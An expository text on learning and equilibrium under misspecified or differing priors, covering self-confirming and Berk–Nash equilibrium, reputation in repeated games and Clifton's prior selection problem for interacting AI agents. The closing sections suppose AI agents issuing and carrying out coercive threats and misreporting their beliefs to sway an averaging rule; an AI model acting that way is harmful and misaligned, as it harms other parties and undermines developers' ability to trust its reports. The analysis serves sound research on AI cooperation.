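Suppose the planner in the ten-round game gives grim trigger a probability of 4% and the defector 96%, but its partner plays tit for tat. The planner defects in round one, sees its partner cooperate, and becomes certain that it has provoked a grim trigger player. It therefore defects in every later round, and its partner does too, as the planner predicts. The planner finishes with 14 points. Cooperating in round two would have restored cooperation and brought the total to 31, but the planner would not discover this however long the game lasted.

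The planner's list lacked the true model, and the planner avoided the one move that would have revealed the omission. Either problem alone can prevent learning. A planner can also fail to learn because two of its models predict the same behaviour in every situation it observes.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies outcomes in which false beliefs survive because nobody tests them. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can still be wrong about how the others would reply to a move that nobody makes.

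*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which a government chooses high or low redistribution and a citizen then decides whether to invest. The government's payoff equals the citizen's, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high.

| Policy | If the citizen invests | If the citizen does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | Citizen 0, government 0.5 | Citizen 1, government 1.5 |
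| Low redistribution | Citizen 2, government 2 | Citizen 1, government 1 |

Under low redistribution the citizen would invest, and both would get 2. But suppose the government believes the citizen will not invest under either policy. It then expects 1 from low redistribution and 1.5 from high, so it chooses high. The citizen doesn't invest, the government gets the 1.5 it expected, and it never sees evidence against its belief about low redistribution.

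A government that is less than certain may find a trial worthwhile. Suppose it thinks the citizen would invest under low redistribution with probability w, and it will face the same choice n times. If it tries low redistribution once and then keeps the better policy, it gets 2n with probability w and 1 + 1.5(n − 1) otherwise. If it never tries, it gets 1.5n. The trial is worth making if

w > 1/(n + 1)

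With 99 rounds to come, a probability just above 1% is enough. If w is zero, no number of rounds is enough.

Even very patient players can keep some false beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine explain that these players experiment enough to learn the immediate replies to their own deviations. They can still be wrong about play two or more steps away from the usual course, because they rarely reach those situations and so gain little from experimenting there.

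Small experiments can also mislead. In another example, an agency sets policy for two countries, each of which can offer foreign investors a monopoly or make them compete. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's share is larger under monopoly. If only one country abolishes monopolies, the investor moves all its investment to the other. The agency may then conclude that competition drives investment away, even though the investor would stay in both countries if both abolished monopolies.

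With three or more players, mistaken beliefs can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which players 1 and 2 can each leave an arrangement, and player 3 replies without knowing which of them left. One reply makes leaving worthwhile for player 1, and the other makes it worthwhile for player 2. If each expects the reply that would hurt it, both stay, so player 3 never replies and neither learns that one of them is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine had stated a theorem giving conditions under which every self-confirming outcome is also a Nash outcome, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample.

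Knowledge of the other players' payoffs can sometimes replace an experiment. If the government knows what the citizen stands to gain and believes the citizen is rational, it can work out that the citizen would invest under low redistribution. Dekel and colleagues build this kind of inference into a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium. They don't apply it to a player who has already done something unexpected, because the surprise may mean the others were wrong about that player's payoffs.

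Laboratory evidence suggests that acting on untested beliefs is expensive. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Responders who reject an offer know how much they are giving up, but proposers don't know when a different offer would have earned them more. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. But subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so these losses partly reflect a lack of time to learn.

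### Models that fit equally well

A country may watch a rival for decades without learning whether it would carry out a nuclear threat, because a bluffing rival and a serious one can behave identically until the threat is tested. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton calls models of a rival unidentifiable if they assign the same probabilities to everything the planner can observe, so that no amount of data can separate them. Identifiability is weak when the models' predictions differ but a realistic amount of data is unlikely to reveal the difference. If a threat is tested once in 1,000 interactions, for example, a planner that watches 100 interactions has about a 90% chance of seeing no test.

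Clifton's example is an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, with a responder who regards offers below 0.4 as unfair. Let F be how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I how much it expects to gain in future games from a reputation for rejecting one. It accepts an unfair offer only if the offer is greater than F + I. In the fairness model, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05. In the reputation model, F is 0.05 and I is 0.15. Under either model, the responder accepts offers above 0.2 and rejects offers below it, so the two likelihoods are always equal:

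P(fairness | data) ÷ P(reputation | data) = [P(fairness) ÷ P(reputation)] × [P(data | fairness) ÷ P(data | reputation)] = P(fairness) ÷ P(reputation)

Suppose a proposer who has watched many such games meets the responder in a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder accepts anything above 0.15 under the fairness model and anything above 0.05 under the reputation model. An offer just above 0.15 leaves the proposer with about 0.85 under either model. An offer just above 0.05 leaves about 0.95 under the reputation model and nothing under the fairness model. The lower offer is better if the proposer assigns the reputation model a probability above 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5%.

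A proposer who started at 90% on the reputation model therefore makes the lower offer, with an expected gain of 0.005. If the fairness model is true, that proposer loses 0.85. A proposer who started at 50% makes the safe offer. Watching more ordinary games, however many, would not change either decision.

Clifton recommends choosing such priors carefully and having agents average over all the models that fit. An agent that keeps only the most probable model would make the lower offer even at 51%, although its expected payoff from that offer is only about 0.48.

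Clifton also gives two reasons why the problem is worse with strategic agents than with ordinary data. Agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs, which multiplies the number of models that could fit, and an agent may deliberately hide its type. A bluffer, for example, has reason to behave like someone who is serious. In the ultimatum game, the planner could tell the two models apart by offering 0.1 in a one-off game and risking a small sum, but it can't test a nuclear threat at such low risk.

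### When the true model is missing

Data can move probability among the models in a prior but, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist*, note, never to a model outside it. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, review what happens to a planner's beliefs when the true model is missing. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, they concentrate on the models closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the partner takes action a with true probability q(a), the divergence of model m is

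Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) ÷ m(a))

This is the average log-loss per round from using m instead of the true probabilities.

Suppose a partner cooperates at random half the time, but the planner considers only cooperation rates of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the true rate are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the planner becomes sure of 0.6, which has the smallest. If 50 of the first 100 moves are cooperative, those moves are already about 800 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3.

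If the planner considers only 0.25 and 0.75, the two models fit equally well and its beliefs never settle. Each cooperative move triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each defection divides them by three. If the planner starts with equal weights, five more cooperative moves than defections make it 99.6% sure of 0.75, and the reverse makes it equally sure of 0.25. In an endless game, it keeps swinging between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other, whatever its starting weights.

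In a game, the planner's actions affect what it observes, so the best-fitting model can depend on its plan. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) therefore defines an equilibrium in which each player's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and each player assigns probability only to the models that best fit the observations these policies produce. If the players' actions settle down, they settle at such an equilibrium. Even the best-fitting model may fit badly there, whereas beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium match what players observe.

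In one example, a buyer names a price to a seller. The item's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the item is worth 60 more to the buyer. The seller accepts any price above what the item is worth to them, so a higher price attracts better items. Every model on the buyer's list omits this link, so in each one the average value of the items sold is the same at every price.

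At a price of 40, the buyer gets items worth 80 on average, which fits its belief that the average is 80 at every price. Given that belief, the expected gain from a price x is (x/100) × (80 − x), which is highest at 40. But the best price is 60, where the expected gain is 18 instead of 16. A long spell at 60 doesn't help much, because the buyer then sees items worth 90 on average, concludes that the average is 90 at every price, and lowers its price to 45. Items then average 82.5, and the price drifts back towards 40.

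Sometimes no single action is stable. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist that charges either 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. It considers only certain straight-line demand curves, none of which passes through both of those points. While it charges 2, the best-fitting model predicts that charging 10 would bring in 100, more than the 68 it is earning. When it switches, it earns only 20, and the models that now fit best predict more revenue at the lower price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36. When it does, it expects to sell about 6.7 units but sells an average of 2.

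### Players who know their models may be wrong

The monopolist never considers that its whole list might be wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who do. Each player has a set of conjectures about the others, all consistent with what it observes, but treats each one as an approximation. To evaluate an action x under a conjecture q, it considers every alternative p and calculates

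min over p of [U(x, p) + c(p, q)]

U(x, p) is the expected payoff of x if the others behave according to p, and c(p, q) is a penalty that is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. When the penalty is small, the player takes even distant alternatives to q seriously. A player with several conjectures combines their values, for example by taking the lowest.

In one of Formenti's examples, player 1 chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0.5 and a risky one with a payoff of 1 if player 2 goes left and 0 if player 2 goes right. In a Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 knows that player 2 goes left half the time, but still considers every other probability p, and values each action at the minimum over p of its expected payoff plus a penalty of (p − 0.5)². The risky action is then worth 0.25, its value at p = 0, while the safe action is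 still worth 0.5. Player 1 therefore always plays safe, and the Nash equilibrium no longer holds.

This caution can make player 1 pass up the better action when its conjecture is right. With the same kind of penalty, player 1 takes the risky action only if it thinks player 2 goes left more than three quarters of the time, whereas a player that trusted its conjecture would take it if it thought player 2 goes left more than half the time.

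Caution can also keep a false belief from being tested. Suppose the government in the redistribution game thinks there is a 60% chance that the citizen would invest under low redistribution. If it trusts this estimate, it expects 1.6 from the policy and tries it, even if it cares only about the current round. If it applies the quadratic penalty, it values the policy at only 1.35, so it keeps the familiar policy, which yields 1.5, and learns nothing. Formenti shows that making players more cautious allows more self-confirming outcomes under two conditions, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs, but not in general. More informative feedback can only remove such outcomes. The theory describes stable outcomes but doesn't model how players would reach them.

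### Exploration, sampling and tests

An agent can test a belief directly by deliberately exploring, but this loses points and can do lasting damage with a partner such as a grim trigger player. Exploration also works poorly when the agent's list of models omits the true one, as the buyer's return to a price of 40 shows. Esponda and Pouzo note that such an agent may keep expecting to benefit from further experiments, so its behaviour never settles even where a short-sighted agent's would.

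Posterior sampling, covered in the previous section, explores without a separate rule for when to explore, but it rarely tries unlikely models. It is also risky when a single decision matters a lot. In the one-off ultimatum game, a proposer that gives the two models equal probability and samples one makes the lower offer half the time. If the fairness model is true, this proposer earns about 0.43 on average, while one that averages over both models earns 0.85.

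A planner can also check whether its models fit the partner's behaviour at all. Albrecht and colleagues point out that posterior probabilities can't show this, because they only compare the listed models with one another. They describe a statistical test by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy that compares the partner's actions with artificial actions drawn from the hypothesised model in the same situations.

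The algorithm gives each sequence of actions a score. To compute one such score, it divides the probability the model gave each action by the highest probability the model gave any action in that round, then averages the results. The algorithm then generates many more artificial sequences to estimate how far the scores would differ by chance if the model were correct. If the real difference is too unusual, the planner rejects the model. The planner can test either a single model or the weighted average of its whole list this way.

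Small errors take many observations to detect. Suppose a model predicts cooperation 60% of the time and the partner cooperates 50% of the time. After ten rounds, a typical count of 5 is well within one standard deviation of the predicted 6. After 100 rounds, a typical count of 50 is about two standard deviations below the predicted 60. The choice of score also matters. The score described above can never reject the no-information model, because every action gets a ratio of 1 under that model. Albrecht and colleagues know of no score that works perfectly in general, so they combine several.

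Such a test could detect the monopolist's error, because sales at the higher price keep falling short of the monopolist's forecast. It couldn't detect the errors of the buyer who always pays 40, the government that never tries low redistribution, or the proposer who has watched only ordinary games, because their observations fit their models.

A planner that rejects its models still has to act. Albrecht and colleagues suggest it could switch to the plan with the best worst-case payoff or come up with new models. New models may allow a better plan, but the planner then needs a prior over those as well.

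## When each agent has its own prior

When two planners meet, each has to predict how the other will act on a prior that may differ from its own.

### The common prior assumption

Harsanyi avoided part of this problem by giving both firms in his example the same distribution R*. Game theorists call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine. Under it, players can differ in their beliefs only because they have observed different things. For example, one planner may have met only defectors while another has met several grim trigger players, but they would agree about the next partner if they exchanged records.

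Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he showed that if players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each of them maximises expected payoff, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players may respond to related signals, and nobody gains by departing from the action their signal suggests. For example, Ann and Bob could watch a coin toss, with Ann playing up and Bob playing left after heads, and Ann playing down and Bob playing right after tails.

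Aumann's main argument for a common prior is that probabilities differ from tastes. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. He sees no rational basis for people to hold different probabilities if they have always had the same information. Assuming a common prior also lets economists isolate the effects of information.

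He added that a theory without a common prior predicts much less. In his example, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the column player pays the row player the number shown.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee a gain of 1 by playing top, and the column player can limit the loss to 1 by playing left, so one would expect rational players to do this. But suppose the row player always plays middle or bottom, and believes that two thirds of the time the column player picks the column where the row player wins 9. The column player always plays centre or right, and believes that two thirds of the time the row player picks the row where the row player loses 9. Each expects to win 3 points from the other and is choosing a best response to its beliefs. Aumann concludes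 that different priors can hide the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to study.

### Objections to a common prior

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, takes up Aumann's question of why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, even though Savage's theory derives both from each person's own preferences. Savage's axioms require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not with anyone else's.

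Two people who know nothing can also disagree without either being unreasonable, as the competing priors for an unknown share show. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1995), Morris found that such disagreements can cause large price bubbles while traders learn. Suppose an asset will pay either 1 or 0, and traders will first see the result of one trial with the same unknown chance of success. Some traders have a uniform prior and others have the Jeffreys prior, so all of them value the asset at 0.50. After a success, the Jeffreys traders value it at 3/4 and the others at 2/3. After a failure, the Jeffreys traders value it at 1/4 and the others at 1/3. If the more optimistic group sets the price after the trial, the asset will sell for either 3/4 or 1/3, which is 0.54 on average. Every trader would pay up to 0.54 today, in order to resell an asset that they all think is worth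 0.50.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the prior in Aumann's model has no clear meaning. On one reading, the model is just a way to record what players now believe about the world and about one another's beliefs. The prior then describes no belief that anyone ever held, so it is unclear what sharing it would mean. On the other, the players held this prior at an earlier stage, before they had any information. Gul considers this reading un-Bayesian, partly because players would have to assign probabilities to their own future actions.

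*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) tries to answer this kind of objection without relying on an earlier stage. One way is to look at bets. If two players have a common prior, it can never be common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet against each other. The players in Aumann's example fail this test, because each expects to take 3 points from the other.

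Hanson (2006) argues that agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. Suppose two planners know that a random factory setting gave one of them a 4% prior on grim trigger and the other 6%, and that the setting had nothing to do with how common grim trigger players are. Neither has any reason to trust its own number more than the other's. This is a good argument against keeping a prior that an agent knows is arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which number the planners should use instead.

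### A small chance of an unusual partner

Even when players share a prior, a slight change to it can make them behave very differently. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose the planner believes its partner plays grim trigger with probability 1/2 and is otherwise a strategic player, who maximises its own score and knows the planner's prior.

A strategic partner has a reason to imitate grim trigger, because the planner will stop cooperating as soon as it recognises a strategic player. In one equilibrium, both cooperate for eight rounds, a strategic partner defects in round nine while the planner still cooperates, and both defect in round ten. The planner scores 25 points and its strategic partner 30, compared with 10 each under common knowledge of rationality. The planner risks cooperating in round nine because its partner may really be a grim trigger player, in which case the planner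 will score 3 in that round and 5 in the next. If the probability of grim trigger is below 3/7, this is no longer an equilibrium, because the planner would do better by defecting in round eight.

In a longer game, a much smaller probability is enough. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a player who gives its partner a small probability q of playing tit for tat and otherwise expects a strategic player. With the usual payoffs, they proved that the strategic partner plays tit for tat as long as the number of remaining rounds is more than

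6/q + 2

The proof compares what the partner gains by defecting with what it loses by being recognised as strategic. Payoffs here are points above the mutual-defection payoff. With n rounds left after a cooperative move, the first player can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good. This earns 2 points per round against tit for tat and loses at most 1 point against a strategic partner, so the first player can expect at least 2qn − 1 points. A partner that plays tit for tat never finishes more than 5 points behind the first player, so it also expects a large gain when n is large. A partner that defects gains at most 4 points once and nothing afterwards, because both players defect after one of them has shown itself to be strategic.

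When q is 1%, the limit is 602 rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, both players therefore cooperate for about the first 9,400, if we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium. The limit does not depend on the length of the game, so the share of rounds with any defection shrinks as the game gets longer. In a ten-round game, the formula does not guarantee any cooperation unless q is above 75%, but Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are looser than necessary.

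Even if the first player knows that its partner is strategic, the partner still imitates tit for tat if it isn't certain that the first player knows. The partner hopes to deceive the first player, and the first player pretends to be deceived because it benefits too. The same holds if the doubt lies further up the chain of beliefs about beliefs, as long as it is not common knowledge that the partner is strategic.

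However, the result depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who think their partner might enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both still defect throughout. Long cooperation is possible when both players' payoffs are in doubt, but it isn't certain, because each player cooperates only if it expects the other to.

### How much a free choice of prior can explain

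Tit for tat is one of many unusual types a theorist could add. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a long but finite game with a little uncertainty about payoffs can have equilibria with payoffs close to any individually rational ones. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least what a player can guarantee against opponents who try to minimize that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point per round.

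For example, suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 4 points per round and the second 1.5. Both averages are above the 1 point per round that each player gets when there are no unusual types, so the right kind of unlikely type can support this unequal arrangement in a long enough game. One such type follows the pattern until someone departs from it, then defects for good. With a few tit for tat players, the players get nearly 3 points each per round, and with a few players of this new type they could get nearly 4 and 1.5. The payoffs in the game are almost certainly the same in all three cases.

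A theorist who can choose the unlikely type after seeing how people played can therefore explain almost any result. To make a prediction, they need separate evidence about which types exist and how common they are. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* tries to supply such evidence for the model of Kreps and colleagues by deriving the uncertainty about tit-for-tat players from an evolutionary process instead of assuming it.

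Small doubts don't always have such large effects. Cripps and Thomas (2000) studied endless games in which one player has private information. If that player is far more patient than the other, even a slight doubt can abruptly change the set of equilibrium payoffs, but if the two are equally patient, a wide range of payoffs remains possible, much as it would without the doubt.

In its introduction, *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also follows Morris in rejecting the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. For example, a rational player defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma whatever its prior. But when the best action depends on beliefs about the other player, a theory that allows any prior predicts little.

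### An attacker that exploits the defender's prior

Planners in direct conflict also have reasons to manipulate each other's beliefs. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) computes how an attacker should manipulate a defender's beliefs. The attacker crosses a grid towards a goal while the defender watches. After six steps, the defender places one of two barriers. A type-1 attacker has a detailed map of the area near the start but only a coarse map near the goal, and a type-2 attacker has the reverse. Barrier 1 works better against type 1, and barrier 2 against type 2.

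A type-1 attacker can take its own route, which reveals its type, or imitate type 2's route. After seeing type 2's route, the defender is indifferent between the barriers if it thinks the probability that the attacker is type 1 is about 26%. How often the type-1 attacker imitates type 2 depends on the defender's prior.

| Prior probability of type 1 | How often type 1 imitates type 2 | Probability of type 1 after the defender sees type 2's route | Barrier chosen after that route |
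|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 26% | Indifferent |
| 50% | 36% | 26% | 1 or 2 at random |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | Always 2 |

When the defender strongly suspects type 1, the attacker usually reveals its type, because frequent imitation would not be convincing. When the defender thinks type 1 is unlikely, the attacker always hides its type, and the defender places the wrong barrier one time in five. With equal priors, hiding raises the attacker's average payoff to −0.841, from −0.978 in a game where the defender knows the attacker's type.

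Guan and colleagues assume that both players know the prior. Suppose instead that the attacker plans for a prior of 50% when the defender's is 80%, and the defender knows that type 1 imitates 36% of the time. After seeing type 2's route, the defender gives type 1 a probability of 59% and places barrier 1. The deception would have been useful if the attacker had been right about the defender's prior, but here the attacker gets −0.80 from the rest of the game, worse than the −0.67 it would have got by taking its own route.

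### The prior selection problem

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) asks what could go wrong when separate developers build AI agents that interact. Even if the developers agree on how to judge whether an outcome is good and fair, they still have to make sure that their agents play the same equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure could select one, but the agents would have to start it from the same prior. Clifton calls the difficulty of getting agents to start from compatible priors the prior selection problem.

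In his example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens serious harm if the Target refuses. The Threatener may or may not be able to commit to carrying out the threat. Suppose the Target loses 20 points if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. If the Target assigns probability p to the Threatener being committed, it expects to lose 100p points by refusing, so it gives in if p is above 20%. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects the Target to give in. To predict this, it assumes the Target's p is the same as its own.

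| Target's p | Threatener's p | What a committed Threatener does | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Makes no threat | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | Threatens, and the Target gives in | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | Makes no threat | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | Threatens, the Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat | 100 |

The Threatener carries out the threat only when its own p is above 20% and the Target's is below 20%, so it never does if the two agents have the same prior. A small difference can be enough, such as 21% for the Threatener and 19% for the Target. If their priors are 90% and 30%, the Threatener doesn't have to carry out the threat, because the Target would give in with either prior. As with nuclear threats, experience may not correct the difference until someone tests the threat.

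### When different priors do not prevent agreement

Suppose two players must divide a dollar that is worth 1 today, 0.60 tomorrow and nothing afterwards. Each is certain that it will make the final offer tomorrow. The other player would have to accept any offer then, so each expects to get the whole 0.60 and won't settle for less today. Their demands add up to 1.20, but only 1 is available, so they can't agree today. Economists have long used examples like this to explain delays in bargaining.

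*Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that the result can change if the bargaining lasts longer. Suppose there are four days, the dollar loses 40% of its value each day, and each player is always certain that it will make every remaining offer. On the third day they can't agree, for the same reason as before. If they also fail to agree on the second day, they must therefore wait until the fourth, when each expects to take the whole dollar. That dollar is worth 0.36 on the second day, so whoever makes the offer then must give up 0.36 and can keep at most 0.64. On the first day, each player expects to be the one who keeps that 0.64, so each demands its value after a day's wait, 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384. The two demands add up to 0.768, which is less than the whole dollar, so the players agree immediately.

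Yildiz proved more generally that players who will remain optimistic for long enough agree at once, because their future optimism leaves little to gain by waiting. The theorem assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and that neither revises its beliefs much during the bargaining. Yildiz later found that when players do learn, they may delay agreement because each is waiting for events to change the other's mind.

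Yildiz's players know that their priors differ, whereas Clifton's Threatener wrongly assumes that the Target shares its prior. If the Threatener knew that the Target's p was 10%, it would expect a refusal and make no threat. The harm in Clifton's example therefore comes from the Threatener's mistake about the Target's prior, not from the difference alone. Known differences can also cause losses, but in Yildiz's two-day example the players lose 40% of a dollar instead of carrying out a threat.

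### What developers could do about it

Developers could agree in advance on how their agents will form beliefs without agreeing on every detail of the agents' design. Clifton suggests that, only in high-stakes encounters, both agents use the probability that best fits the data they have both seen, according to an agreed measure of fit. For example, if three of 40 comparable threats in the shared record were backed by a real commitment, minimizing log-loss would give a probability of 7.5%. This works less well for new kinds of threat, because the record contains little relevant data and the probability depends mostly on the agreed rule.

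Asking the agents to report their beliefs and averaging their answers would be simpler, but the agents have reasons to lie. If both agents' p is 30% and both report it honestly, the Target gives in and loses 20 points. If the Target reports 5% instead, the average falls to 17.5%, and the Threatener makes no threat.

Disclosure has the same weakness unless each agent can check what the other discloses, perhaps by inspecting its design. Even then, developers might start to choose priors for their effect on others. A developer could reduce the threats its agent receives by making the agent visibly give every threat a low probability of being real. Yildiz similarly notes that players in his model do better the more optimistic they are, so they would try to build a reputation for optimism if their beliefs were not known.

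Developers could instead build a single agent to act for all of them. This would remove the need for two agents to predict or punish each other, but rival developers may not trust one another enough to do it. A commenter on Clifton's post also worried that a single agent would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

Another approach is to design the encounter so that priors matter less. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (2023) proves that only one bargaining rule makes an agent's decisions to take part and to report its private value truthfully independent of its prior, while also meeting several other requirements, such as not needing outside money. A simpler rule that also makes priors irrelevant is to fix a price in advance and trade only if both sides accept it. If the price is 50, a seller who values the item at 30 should accept and one who values it at 60 should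 refuse, whatever either believes about the buyer. But the rule prevents some trades that would benefit both sides, such as one between the seller who values the item at 60 and a buyer who values it at 80.

The replies to Clifton's post disagree about whether to concentrate on coordinating priors. One commenter argued that prior selection is just part of the broader problem that an agent may not know who its partner is. The commenter said that developers who could closely coordinate their agents' priors could deploy one agent instead, and that research should look for agents that cope with unfamiliar and imperfect partners. The commenter also doubted that two agents could both have accurate Bayesian beliefs about each other, since each would then need beliefs about itself.

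Another commenter answered that such beliefs are well defined if the agents agree on a set of possible worlds, even if they give those worlds different probabilities. The reflective oracles of Leike and colleagues support this in principle. This commenter also thought that developers might be able to coordinate on some things but not everything, so they would need both shared priors and robustness to mismatches. Clifton replied that game theory usually avoids the regress by assuming a common prior, but that someone still has to choose that prior. He thought the formal model was useful partly because it shows that Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the problem.

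The case for doing both is stronger, because robustness reduces the damage in Clifton's example without removing it. Suppose the Threatener gains 20 points if the Target gives in and loses 100 if it has to carry out the threat. If the Threatener is unsure of the Target's prior, it should make the threat only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the Target's p is above 20%. It will then make fewer threats than if it assumed the Target shared its prior. But even if its estimates are accurate, up to one in six of its threats could end in the worst outcome, and it needs a prior over the Target's prior to make those estimates.
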